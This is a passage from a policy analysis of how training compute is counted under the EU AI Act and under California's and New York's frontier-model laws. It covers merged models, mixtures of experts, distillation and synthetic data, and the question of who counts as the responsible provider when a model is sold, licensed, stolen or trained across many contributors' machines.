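Erben and colleagues estimate that pretraining the largest Llama 3 model took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, took about 3.5 × 10^23, or about 1% as much. If Meta had averaged three fine-tuned branches of that size, counting each training job once would give about 3.9 × 10^25. Adding the three branches' totals would count pretraining three times and give 1.15 × 10^26, which is above California's threshold, even though the merged model would have had only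 about 3% more training than its base.

Joining expert modules has produced larger gains than averaging. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) wanted to let several organisations contribute to one model without sharing their data. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of public text. Each data owner then copied this model, froze its original weights and trained an additional expert beside them on 50 billion tokens of its own data. Because every new expert learned to work alongside the same frozen model, the developers could combine them in one network without training them together.

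On 31 tasks, the combined model averaged 52.4, compared with 42.4 for the public model and 47.6 for the best earlier method of combining models. Shi and colleagues report an average relative gain of 41% over the public model, but the combined model's average score was 24% higher. In a smaller version with four sets of data, the combined model scored 47.8, while plain averaging scored 39.6, worse than the mathematics model alone (42.5).

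Shi and colleagues also compared their method with joint training, which is a more useful test for a compute rule. In the four-set version, an ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained on all the data scored 46.3 with the same compute, slightly less than the merged model, and 51.5 with twice the compute. In a separate experiment, they started with a stronger base, trained on 4 trillion tokens, and added experts for mathematics and code. This merged model scored 52.8, while a conventional model that continued from the same checkpoint with an equal training budget scored 49.8. The merged model needed two and a half times as much compute to answer a question, which may explain part of its advantage. Even so, separate training was about as productive per FLOP as joint training, which supports counting the experts' compute in full.

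Morrison and colleagues found something similar when they extended the method to later stages of training. They averaged the parts the experts shared, kept the experts themselves separate and trained only a small router after the merge, using 5% of the fine-tuning data. The combined model scored 49.1 on the tests where simple averaging had scored 6.5. A single model retrained on all the new data scored 47.8 without the further pretraining stage and 50.5 with it.

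The counting rule also determines whether a small model like the original FlexOlmo exceeds the Commission's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models. If each contribution is treated as ordinary training of 7 billion parameters, the base took about 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP and the experts together took about 1.7 × 10^22. Counting each distinct job once gives about 5.9 × 10^22, which is below the threshold. If each of the eight experts were instead counted as a parent with its own copy of the base, the sum would be about 3.5 × 10^23. Running the frozen weights during the experts' training adds some compute, but not enough to bring the count of distinct jobs up to 10^23.

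### The warning against summing

Erben and colleagues warned the Commission that a threshold can steer developers away from useful techniques, such as merging, that add a lot to a model's counted compute. If the compute of two separately trained models is added together when a developer merges them, the legal total may double while capability hardly changes. A developer with two unrelated models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP would cross 10^25 by merging them, and might reasonably decide that a gain of two or three points was not worth the extra duties.

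The warning applies most strongly to adding the parents' totals, which Erben and colleagues do not recommend. In Annex 1 of their study, they advise providers to count the "unique contributions" to a merged model. If the models share a base, providers count its compute once and add the compute used to specialise each model. This is the distinct-job rule, and it removes most of the penalty for merging related models, but not the penalty for merging unrelated ones. In the forked example, merging in the smaller branch raises the total from 8 × 10^24 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

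Leaving out discarded branches, as Erben and colleagues also recommend, fits awkwardly with merging. A rejected checkpoint adds nothing to the count while it is unused, but all of its own training counts once the developer includes it in an average, even with a small weight. Khalifa and colleagues reused such checkpoints, which developers usually throw away. Including them will normally have little effect on the total, because fine-tuning a branch takes little compute compared with training the base model.

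Erben and colleagues treat mixture-of-experts models differently. If ten models of 10^25 FLOP each are combined into one such model, they suggest counting only the compute of the largest constituent, 10^25 FLOP, rather than the total of 10^26, because the combined model may draw on existing abilities without creating new ones. They acknowledge that developers could hide compute by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones, and say that regulators should reconsider if this happens.

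This makes the total depend on how the developer combines the models. Three unrelated models of 4 × 10^24 FLOP each would count as 1.2 × 10^25 after averaging but as 4 × 10^24 if they became experts in one network. If they handled text, images and sound and the developer fused them into a single model, the developer would add all three under Annex 1, which again gives 1.2 × 10^25. Averaging therefore gets a higher count than joining experts, although joining experts has worked much better. The results from Shi and colleagues also weaken the argument that joined models only draw on what their parts could already do. On nine multiple-choice tests, none of the specialised models beat the public model, but the combined model did.

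The Commission did not adopt the exception for mixtures of experts. Its rule on inherited weights does not distinguish between methods of combining them. The guidelines don't explicitly say that a shared base model counts only once, but they refer to the compute used to train the combined weights, and the base was trained only once. The natural interpretation is therefore to count each training job once.

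### Who provides a merged model in the EU

Suppose a company downloads the three unrelated models, each trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, combines them and releases the result under its own name. The cumulative total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, but the EU text can be read in two ways on who, if anyone, has to notify the Commission.

On one reading, the company is the provider of a new model. The Commission's annex refers to cases in which a model "has been created by combining model weights", and a company that creates a model and releases it under its own name seems to fit the Act's definition of a provider. The company would then have to include the parent models' compute and take on the systemic-risk duties, as would a student who did the same thing on a home computer.

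On the other reading, the company has only modified existing models. A merge uses almost no compute, so it falls far short of the one-third threshold, and the company would not be a provider. The three original developers would each have a model well below 10^25 FLOP, and nobody would have to notify the Commission about the merged model.

The one-third test is itself ambiguous here, because it assumes a single original model. If one of the three is the original and the training behind the other two counts as compute used for the modification, the modification is 200% of the original and the company is a provider after all. In the forked example, the answer would depend on where the count begins:

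| Model treated as the original | Compute brought in by the merge | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| The base, at 6 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 | 50% |
| The smaller branch, at 7 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | 29% |
| The larger branch, at 8 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^24 | 13% |

Only the first row exceeds a third, and the guidelines give no way to choose between them.

The new-model reading seems better when the parent models are unrelated. The one-third test assumes that a modifier trains the model on additional data, and a merge involves no training. The test is also only indicative, so a merge that greatly changed a model's capabilities could make the company a provider however little compute it used. When someone blends a slightly different version into a downloaded model, the modification reading makes more sense, and it spares thousands of hobbyists from duties they could not meet. The Commission says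 it will assess individual cases, but a company planning a merge cannot reliably predict the result.

Merges within one company raise fewer questions. If a provider averages several branches from one pretraining run, the result belongs to the same model's lifecycle. If it merges models from two separate pretraining runs, it is unclear which of the two lifecycles the merged model continues, but the company is the provider either way.

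Organisations that plan a joint model, as in FlexOlmo, also have some guidance. When different members of a consortium develop a model and the consortium puts it on the market, the Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider, although the provider may be the consortium itself. This doesn't help when independent developers publish compatible experts and someone unconnected to them combines the experts, because there is no coordinator.

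### Models that are only used together

Developers can also combine models without producing new weights. A program can send the same question to several models and choose or blend their answers, or a router can send each question to the model most likely to answer it well. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a law-firm note written while California's Senate Bill 1047 was pending, describes a "mixture of agents", in which a model receives the user's question together with other models' answers to it. Researchers combined six openly accessible models this way and beat GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on an automated test of chat quality. Each of the six had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and Harned thought it unclear how the thresholds would apply to such a group.

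Erben and colleagues would not add up the compute of models that are merely used together, because this does not change their parameters. The Commission's sentence on merging likewise covers only combined or integrated weights. So six models of 9 × 10^24 FLOP each count separately and remain below the EU threshold, even if a product always uses all six and their training took 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP in total.

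Erben and colleagues defend this by arguing that a group of models typically has no abilities that its members lack, so models without high-impact capabilities are unlikely to gain them as a group. They have a point, since a router that picks the best model for each question can't do better than that model on that question. But groups that blend answers can do better than any single member on a broad set of tasks. In the FlexOlmo experiments, the best earlier method scored 47.6 by blending two models' predictions for each question, while the best single model scored 42.4.

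The boundary can also separate systems that behave almost identically. Ito and colleagues' merged classifiers gave roughly the same predictions as the original networks did when run separately and their outputs added. If someone managed this with three language models trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP each, the merged model would have a lineage total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, while the three separate models would stay at 4 × 10^24 each.

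A rule based on weights is more practical because a regulator can tell when it applies by checking whether the models have been combined into one set of weights. Counting the compute of a group of models together would raise harder questions, such as whether to count both models in full when a product uses the second for only one question in a hundred, and whether the total should change whenever the company replaces a model. The Commission could still examine an individual model in a group and designate it as having systemic risk, but it would be judging that model's capabilities or impact, and the ability that worried it might exist only when the models work together.

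## Capability passed on without passing on weights

A lineage total adds up the training jobs whose weights went into a model, so it leaves out anything that reaches the model by another route. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, a post co-written with Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, pretraining took 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Developers now also rely heavily on other routes, using models to write training data for other models or grade their answers.

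### Teachers, students and graders

In distillation, a developer trains a new model (the student) on the outputs of an existing one (the teacher), without copying the teacher's weights into the student.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. After "The capital of France is", a teacher might give "Paris" 0.95 and "Lyon" 0.01, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. If the developer can see these probabilities, it can train the student to reproduce them. The probabilities, called soft labels, carry more information than the finished text because they also rank the tokens that do not appear in it.

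A developer that has only the teacher's text, not its weights, can still train on that text as if a person had written it. *SERA* (2026), a paper on coding models, describes a common procedure. A program inserts a bug into software that passes its tests, the teacher tries to fix the bug, and the program checks whether the tests pass again. The developer then trains a smaller model on the teacher's attempts. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the teacher, each attempt cost about $0.52, so 100,000 would cost about $52,000.

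Auxiliary models help train a new model without supplying text for it to copy. A reward model scores answers during reinforcement learning, and a value function estimates how well an attempt will turn out while the task is still in progress. The developer uses these scores to adjust the main model, which is usually the only one released.

Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a teacher with 500 billion parameters, then uses it to generate a trillion tokens. Generating a token takes a forward pass, at about two operations per parameter, so generating the data takes 2 × 500 × 10^9 × 10^12 = 1 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer adds nine trillion tokens of ordinary text and trains a 50-billion-parameter student from random weights, which takes 6 × 50 × 10^9 × 10^13 = 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The student's lineage total is 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 6% of the compute used to train its teacher.

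### What the Commission counts

Under paragraph 120 of the European Commission's guidelines, providers must count the forward passes that generate synthetic training data if the data is not publicly accessible. This includes the passes for samples they discard. If the teacher in the example generated three trillion tokens and the developer kept the best trillion, the developer would count 3 × 10^24 FLOP for generating the data instead of 1 × 10^24.

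Under paragraph 122, providers may leave out the compute used for, among other things, generating publicly accessible synthetic data, training the parent model in a distillation, and training auxiliary models such as reward models and value functions. The student's count therefore excludes the teacher's 5 × 10^25 FLOP and comes to 4 × 10^24 FLOP if the generated data stays private, or 3 × 10^24 FLOP if it is public.

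The Commission leaves out public synthetic data because providers may not be able to recognise it. It gives no reason for excluding parent models and auxiliary models. Their training helps determine what the new model can do, and the general rule is to count all compute that contributed to its capabilities. The Commission probably wanted a rule that providers could apply without knowing how someone else's model was trained.

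The reason for excluding public data applies to text that a provider finds on the web, but the wording also covers data that the provider generated itself and then published. If a student model takes 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train and its private training data takes another 1 × 10^24 to generate, the total is above the 10^25 threshold. If the provider publishes that data, the count falls to 9.5 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

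The exclusion for auxiliary models mentions only their training. Running a reward model on every answer it scores also takes compute, which seems to count under the general rule.

### When one company owns both models

The exclusion for parent models fits poorly with the Commission's lifecycle rule. That rule, in paragraph 23, lists distillation among the techniques a provider may use to develop a model, so a company's distilled student would legally be the same model as its teacher. The teacher in the example is far above 10^25 FLOP, so the systemic-risk duties would also apply to the student, even though paragraph 122 seems to leave it at 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

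Paragraph 122 applies the exclusion "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". These words probably cover a model that learns from an earlier version of itself. The earlier training already counts once, as ordinary training, and the provider need not add it again. "Coincides" can't have the broad meaning it has in the lifecycle rule, because a provider could then leave its model's own pretraining out of the total, and paragraph 119 requires providers to count all compute that directly updates the model.

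The provisions fit together best if the lifecycle rule decides which versions are the same model and the exclusion applies only between different models. But the guidelines don't say when a distilled student becomes a different model. The student in the example started from random weights and had its own large pretraining run, so the company could argue that a new lifecycle began with that run. If that argument fails, an outsider who bought the same trillion tokens and trained an identical student would count 4 × 10^24 FLOP for it, while the teacher's owner would count 5.4 × 10^25.

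### A test based on the model's current state

Erben and colleagues, in their study for the Commission's research service, propose two questions for deciding whether a computation counts:

1. Does it directly update the final model's parameters?
2. Does it create inputs made for that model, which depend on the model's current state?

A "yes" to either question means the compute counts. They chose this test because a developer can reuse ordinary synthetic data to train other models, just as it can reuse human-written text, so they see generating it as separate from training. They would leave out the compute for generating the data, even if the data is private, and count the student in the example as 3 × 10^24 FLOP. They acknowledge that recital 111 of the AI Act supports the opposite view, since it lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

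Whether training material depends on the model's current state matters most when a model generates that material itself. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, learned by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, roughly 500 times as much as training on it, which took about 10^11 FLOP. Erben and colleagues count the search as training compute because the moves reflected the program's ability at that moment and would have been much less useful for training another program.

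They also count distillation with soft labels. If the teacher is frozen (its weights no longer change), they count its forward passes but not its training. If the teacher in the example supplied soft labels for all ten trillion tokens, its forward passes alone would take 10^25 FLOP and bring the total to 1.3 × 10^25. The Commission might well reach the same figure, since soft labels are arguably private synthetic data.

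Soft labels often don't depend on the student's state. If the developer chooses the text in advance, a frozen teacher gives the same probabilities whatever the student has learned, and the developer can store them for the next student. By Erben and colleagues' own second question, the compute used to produce these labels should not count. The test works better for on-policy distillation, in which the student writes an answer, the teacher scores each token, and the student's next answers change as a result. Erben and colleagues list distillation as an open accounting problem, so they may not regard their answer as final.

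*How Should Teachers Be Prepared* (2026), a paper on on-policy distillation, reports that training the student took 16.4 GPU-hours with its own method and 18.8 and 36.9 with two others. These figures leave out the teacher's preparation, in which it was first trained by reinforcement learning on situations that the student's own answers created. Under the second question, there is a good case for counting that work because it depended on the student, but the Commission's paragraph 122 treats it as training of a parent model, which the provider may leave out.

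The choice of counting rule has mattered less so far for models used as graders. Erben and colleagues examine a late training stage of Tülu 405B, an open model from the research institute AllenAI, in which several models answered the same prompts and OpenAI's GPT-4o graded the answers. Erben and colleagues exclude the answers and grades because other developers could reuse them. They count the final training step and the probabilities that an unchanged copy of the model gave to each answer, since those are useful only for that model. The counted part took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with 4 × 10^25 for the original training, and raised the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2.

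### Proposals to count the teacher

Casper and colleagues would count the teacher's training as part of the project that produced the student. They criticise the Frontier Model Forum's guidance for a "distillation loophole" because it lets developers leave that training out. They worry that this gives companies an incentive to put most of a project's compute into a teacher and report only the compute used to train the student. Under their exemption for open resources, a developer that used somebody else's free model as the teacher would not count that model's training. It is less clear how much a developer should count if it pays for answers from a closed model.

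Pistillo and Villalobos group distillation with two related reinforcement learning methods in which a trained model speeds up the training of a new one. Writing before the Commission published its guidelines, they found that neither Executive Order 14110 nor the AI Act dealt with this kind of reuse. One of their remedies would apply the law to any student whose teacher is above the threshold, however little compute was used to train the student. The other would lower the threshold for such students about tenfold, to 10^24 FLOP in the EU and 10^25 in the United States.

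The tenfold figure is the weak point of the second remedy. The studies cited for it vary widely. Researchers distilled one model using 50 times less compute, while another student was only 40% smaller than its teacher, and several of the studies compare model sizes, not training compute. In a comparison of performance against training compute, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute. That 2.5-fold reduction would lower the EU threshold only to 4 × 10^24, whereas a tenfold reduction would lower it to 10^24. The student in the example falls between these two thresholds.

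The table applies each rule to the same student, in units of 10^24 FLOP, with the EU's threshold of 10.

| Rule | Compute that counts | Total | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage total | Student's training | 3 | No |
| Commission, private data | Student's training and generated data | 4 | No |
| Commission, public data | Student's training | 3 | No |
| Commission, if both models share a lifecycle | Teacher, student and generated data | 54 | Yes |
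| Erben and colleagues, text only | Student's training | 3 | No |
| Erben and colleagues, soft labels for the generated tokens | Student's training and teacher's forward passes | 4 | No |
| Erben and colleagues, soft labels for all tokens | Student's training and teacher's forward passes | 13 | Yes |
| Casper and colleagues, developer's own closed teacher | Teacher, student and generated data | 54 | Yes |
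| Casper and colleagues, somebody else's free teacher | Student's training and generated data | 4 | No |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, teacher decides | Teacher's training | 50 | Yes |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, tenfold lower threshold | Student's training | 3 | Yes, the threshold is 1 |

### New York's clause on distilled models

New York's legislature wrote something close to the first of Pistillo and Villalobos's remedies into a statute, but with a minimum compute cost. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, originally defined two kinds of frontier model. The first was a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. The second was a model distilled from a model of the first kind, if the new model's compute cost exceeded $5 million. The definition of distillation covered supervised training on a larger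 model's output, so it included training on plain text as well as on soft labels.

Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs roughly $7 million, so the $5 million minimum would have bought about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. The student in the example would have cost about $2 million, which is below the minimum, and its teacher was below 10^26 FLOP anyway. Computation also gets cheaper by a factor of about 1.35 a year, so a fixed dollar minimum would have exempted larger students each year.

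The clause had other gaps. It applied only if the smaller model had "similar or equivalent capabilities", so a regulator would have had to compare the models' abilities, a step that compute thresholds exist largely to avoid. It also covered only students of the largest models, so it would have missed a model distilled from another distilled model. Most importantly, the Act imposed duties only on "large developers", which had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A newcomer that distilled a rival's model for $6 million would have had no duties, even though its model counted as a frontier model. In practice the clause would mostly have applied to students made by the large laboratories themselves.

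The amended Act omits the clause. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law-firm note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

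The amendments repeal the original article and replace it with one modelled on California's law. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the legislature dropped both the cost test and the distillation clause. The New York State Senate's new text uses California's definition of a frontier model, which includes earlier compute only from "a preceding foundation model" that the developer has changed. A student model trained from scratch has no preceding model, so its teacher's compute doesn't count. The governor objected to the bill as a whole, and the wish to match California probably explains the change better than any judgement about distillation.

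### How far to follow the teacher

The case for treating a student model like its teacher is that the two can have similar capability. If a developer can get much of the ability of a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP by using only 4 × 10^24 FLOP, the smaller number is a poor guide to what the student can do. Companies evidently think the gains are worth having. IAPS's policy memo *AI Distillation Attacks* cites evidence, published by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in February 2026, of Chinese companies extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale. A regulator that looks only at compute may not notice this at either the student's developer or the teacher's. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of existing thresholds, found none that attaches a duty to the compute used to run a model, so a company that sells a trillion tokens of answers has no duty under those rules to track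 that compute.

How much distillation contributes is less certain. According to *SERA*, the teacher's ability largely limits the student's, but the student may not get close to that limit. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges policymakers to ask how much distillation adds to the threat before settling on new restrictions. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* warns that the public could come to associate an ordinary research technique with corporate crime.

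The case for counting only the compute behind inherited weights is mostly practical. Developers know which checkpoint they started from, but Erben and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text, let alone which model wrote it. UltraFeedback, a dataset for training models to prefer better answers, drew on 17 models, many of them closed and with undisclosed training compute. A rule that added the teachers' compute would require figures that the student's developer cannot get.

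Adding the teacher's compute would also make the totals less informative. A developer might use the teacher in the example to train twenty students, some small enough to run on a phone. Each would have a total above 5 × 10^25 FLOP, whether it took 10^22 or 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the regulator could no longer tell them apart by their totals. This is a good reason to leave the teacher's compute out of the sum, but not a reason to ignore it.

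The practical objections are much weaker when the same company trained both models, because it knows how much compute each one used. A regulator could require the company to name the teacher and report the teacher's compute next to the student's total, without adding the two. If the teacher belongs to another developer, its name alone would help the Commission decide which students to test, and the Commission could designate any that matched the most advanced models. A company that trained on text of unknown origin would have nothing to report, so the Commission would notice such students only by their abilities.

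## Who is responsible when a model changes hands

A regulator who has worked out how much compute went into a model still has to decide who must act on the figure. Legislators often treat these as one question. In the earlier example of the half-trained checkpoint, the finished model took 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train. That total is the same whoever owns the model, and whether a law places the duties on the start-up that sold the checkpoint, the competitor that finished the training, both or neither.

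The EU compares the compute behind a model with the threshold and uses a separate definition to identify the provider. Compute helps determine the provider only when someone modifies another company's model, under the one-third rule, which is based on the compute they added. In California, a company counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used more than 10^26 operations. A company that buys a very large model can therefore have no duties there, however much compute went into the model.

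### The EU definition of a provider

Under Article 3 of the AI Act, a person, company or other body is the provider of a general-purpose model if it develops the model, or commissions someone else to do so, and then places it on the market under its own name or brand. It makes no difference whether users have to pay. "Placing on the market" means making the model available in the EU for the first time, in the course of a commercial activity. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks every change, shows the same definition as before.

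The definition combines developing a model, naming it and releasing it. One company usually does all three, but different companies can do them when a model changes hands.

If a client pays a contractor to train a model and then releases it under the client's name, the European Commission treats the client as the provider and the contractor's work as part of the lifecycle of the client's model. If the client's model has used 8 × 10^24 FLOP and a contractor adds 4 × 10^24, the client must notify the Commission because the total is now 1.2 × 10^25. The contractor added half of the original compute, but it doesn't become a provider, because the one-third rule applies only to companies not acting for the original provider.

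California's wording is harder to apply to commissioned training. A frontier developer there has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model with computing power that it "has used, or intends to use". The contractor trained the model and ran the machines, while the client initiated the training and paid for it, so both might qualify as frontier developers. Passing the weights back and forth during the job creates no reporting duty, because under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer does not "deploy" a model by giving it to a third party mainly for development or evaluation.

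### Selling a checkpoint or a finished model

None of the Commission's four examples of a provider involves a sale. Under the nearest rule, a developer that first makes a general-purpose model available to another company on the EU market has placed it on the market and is its provider, even if it only copies the model onto one customer's machines.

The start-up that sells its half-trained checkpoint to an EU competitor might therefore become the provider of a model of 7 × 10^24 FLOP, with documentation and copyright duties, although the public will never use that version. It could argue that it sold unfinished work and that the Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market. The guidelines don't settle this. The competitor's position is clearer, because doubling the compute makes it the provider of the finished model. The guidelines include no procedure for transferring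 a notification the start-up has already made, so the competitor would have to send its own and would need the start-up's compute records to do so.

The sale of a finished model is a harder case. Suppose a laboratory outside the EU trains a model, never releases it, and sells all rights to a company that launches the model unchanged in the EU under its own name. Read literally, the definition fits neither company, because the buyer neither developed nor commissioned the model and the laboratory put no name on it. The Commission would probably treat the buyer as the provider, since the buyer controls the weights and chose to launch the model, but it would have to stretch the words "has developed" to do so.

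### Licences and the option to leave out the EU

Under a licence, the developer keeps its rights to the model and lets another company use it. The developer remains the provider of the model, while a licensee that builds it into a product may be the provider of that product, which the Act regulates separately as an AI system. The same applies if the licensee receives the model outside the EU and later sells the product in the EU. Otherwise a developer could avoid the Act by dealing only with intermediaries outside the EU.

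A developer can avoid being treated as the model's provider under EU rules by excluding the EU market "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion has to cover building the model into systems intended for the EU. If a licensee sells such a system there anyway, the licensee becomes the model's provider.

Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and licenses it to an app company on condition that neither the model nor any product containing it reaches the EU. The app company breaks the condition and becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model, even though it added no compute. If it can use the model only through the laboratory's online service, it can't secure the weights or describe the training data. It also can't rely on the limited duties for modifiers, because it hasn't modified the model. The rule works as a deterrent, since a company that can't meet the duties shouldn't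 be selling the product in the EU. The example also shows that the compute a company adds can be a poor guide to whether it should be responsible.

When a developer uploads a model's weights for open release, the developer is the provider, not the site that hosts them. If the open-weight licence excludes the EU, the model would probably lose the exemption from documentation duties, because the Commission accepts very few restrictions on use in a free and open-source licence. In that case, a company that became the provider by bringing the model into the EU could not claim the exemption.

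### What a modifier takes on

A company that changes somebody else's model enough to become its provider does not take on every duty to the same extent.

| Duty | What the modifier must cover |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation | The modification |
| Copyright policy | The data used in the modification |
| Public summary of training content | The data used in the modification |
| Authorised representative in the EU, for companies based elsewhere | Applies in full, unless the open-source exemption covers the model |
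| Notification, risk assessment, incident reports and security, if the model has systemic risk | The whole model |

If the original model was in the systemic-risk class, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, and the modifier must notify the Commission.

There is good reason to treat ordinary and systemic-risk duties differently. Documentation can be split between developers, because a reader can learn about all of the training from the original developer's file and the modifier's together. To assess risk, somebody has to test the resulting model, because a test of the original and a description of the extra training don't show what the new model will do.

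Both parts of this arrangement work better if the original developer helps. The EU already requires such help for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a legal alert on the July amendments, the first provider of such a system stops being its provider once another provider modifies or integrates it, but must still cooperate. The Commission's rules on modified models include no similar duty. A requirement to hand over test results and compute records would be a small burden on the original developer, and the modifier often can't get them any other way.

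### Takeovers and affiliates

When a company buys the shares of a model's developer, the developer still exists, so the EU provider usually stays the same. After SpaceX's purchase of Cursor, any provider duties for Composer 2 remain Cursor's as long as Cursor is a separate company and sells the model under its own name. If the buyer absorbs the developer, general company law decides what happens to the developer's obligations. If the buyer takes only the model, the same difficulties arise as when a model is sold.

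The July amendments do take corporate groups into account in assigning supervision. The Commission's AI Office is now solely responsible for supervising AI systems built on a general-purpose model if the same provider, or related providers, developed both the model and the system, according to CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). This doesn't turn the related companies into a single provider.

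California's Act counts a developer's affiliates only for their revenue. It adds their revenue for the preceding calendar year to the developer's to decide whether the developer is "large" under the $500 million test. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. Suppose a group with revenue of $10 billion buys a frontier developer with revenue of $40 million in June. The developer would then have to publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. It is unclear whether these duties would start at once or only in January, because the Act doesn't specify whether the companies had to be affiliates during the year whose revenue counts.

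The definition of a frontier developer does not mention affiliates' compute. If one subsidiary trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and a sister company adds 5 × 10^25, the model's total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes it a frontier model, but neither company has used enough compute to be a frontier developer. A court could decide that the parent company used both amounts, but the text doesn't require that reading. It is odd to pool a group's revenue but not its compute, since the same managers can direct both.

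New York copied California's definitions but added a definition of "person", which California's list lacks. The New York definition includes a joint venture and a "group of persons acting in concert", so two sister companies working on one model would probably count as a single person.

An earlier version of New York's bill, published by the State Senate, would have let courts ignore the boundaries between affiliated companies if the companies had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to limit liability and this would prevent the state from recovering penalties. Each company would then have been liable for the full amount. The legislature removed this provision before the governor signed the bill.

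### New York's lost rule on transfers

The RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 contained an express rule for the sale of a model, which the EU and California lack. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), if a seller transferred the full intellectual property rights in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, and kept none of those rights, the buyer became the "large developer" and took over the duties.

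The rule was clear about complete sales but not much else. A seller that kept a licence to use the model for research would have remained responsible, even if only the buyer offered it to the public. The rule also did not cover half-trained checkpoints. A checkpoint at 7 × 10^25 operations would not yet have been a frontier model, so selling it would have transferred no duties.

The amendments of March 2026 removed the rule. Like California's Act, the replacement article in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* has no clause on transfers. Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and sells it to a newcomer, which releases it in New York. The newcomer is not a frontier developer because it did not train the model. The laboratory is a frontier developer, but it no longer deploys the model. Only a frontier developer that deploys a model must publish a report before release,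 so neither company has to. The same gap exists in California. It closes only if the buyer has trained a frontier model of its own or trains the purchased one with more than 10^26 operations.

The gap in responsibility is slightly wider in New York because the Act exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state for academic research. A company that buys a model from one of them may be buying a model that never had a responsible developer.

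The amended Act does require some notice of a sale. Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and renew it every two years, or sooner if ownership of the frontier model changes. The statement gives the developer's names, offices and contacts and, if it is privately held, everyone who owns at least 5% of it. Cooley points out that California has no such requirement. The statement doesn't have to name the buyer of a model, although the office can ask for more information. So the office should find out about a sale by a large developer, but this notice doesn't give the buyer any duties. The office can write rules to implement the Act, but it probably can't use them to change who counts as a frontier developer.

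### Joint projects and stolen weights

The Commission usually treats the coordinator of a consortium as the provider of its model, though Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) notes that the provider can be the consortium itself. The legal definition of a provider includes any "other body", which seems broad enough to cover a consortium that has never registered as a company.

The Commission doesn't define "coordinator". It could be the institution that holds the grant, the team that runs the training, or the company that publishes the weights. Partners can agree on one in a contract, which would help the Commission but not bind it. They should also agree on who releases the model. If one partner launches it in March and another launches the same weights under a different name in June, only the March launch makes the model available for the first time, so the second partner could argue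 that it never placed anything on the market.

When a thief publishes the stolen weights of an unreleased model, neither the thief nor the victim meets the full EU definition of a provider. The thief has not developed the model, and the victim has not placed it on the market. A company that downloads the weights and builds a product from them therefore has no upstream provider. Criminal law can deal with the thief, but it does not make anyone responsible for testing the model.

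American law has become weaker on this point. Under the New York text of December 2025, developers had 72 hours to report the theft, escape or accidental release of a frontier model's weights if the incident gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. New York has now adopted California's definition, which covers unauthorised access to weights, or their removal, only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A developer whose frontier model is stolen could therefore have no duty to report the theft itself until somebody is hurt. By then the regulator may be unable to find out who holds copies.

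### A training run spread over the internet

In May 2025 the American start-up Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. The company started from QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and improved it by reinforcement learning. Its technical report describes a system that let anyone with suitable chips take part:

1. A contributor's machine downloads the current weights.
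2. It uses them to generate attempts at mathematics and coding problems.
3. Software checks that the contributor really used the right model, because the company can't assume that strangers are honest.
4. Separate training machines use the accepted attempts to update the weights.
5. The system sends the new weights to the contributors, who continue working while the training machines prepare the next version.

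Many people supplied computation, but Prime Intellect chose the starting model and the tasks, built the software and published the result under its own name. It therefore looks like an ordinary coordinator under the Commission's guidelines. Whether it became the provider of a modified model depends on the one-third rule, and partly on whether generating attempts counts as training compute, which is unsettled. The contributors would not be providers either way, which seems right because none of them could decide what the model would become.

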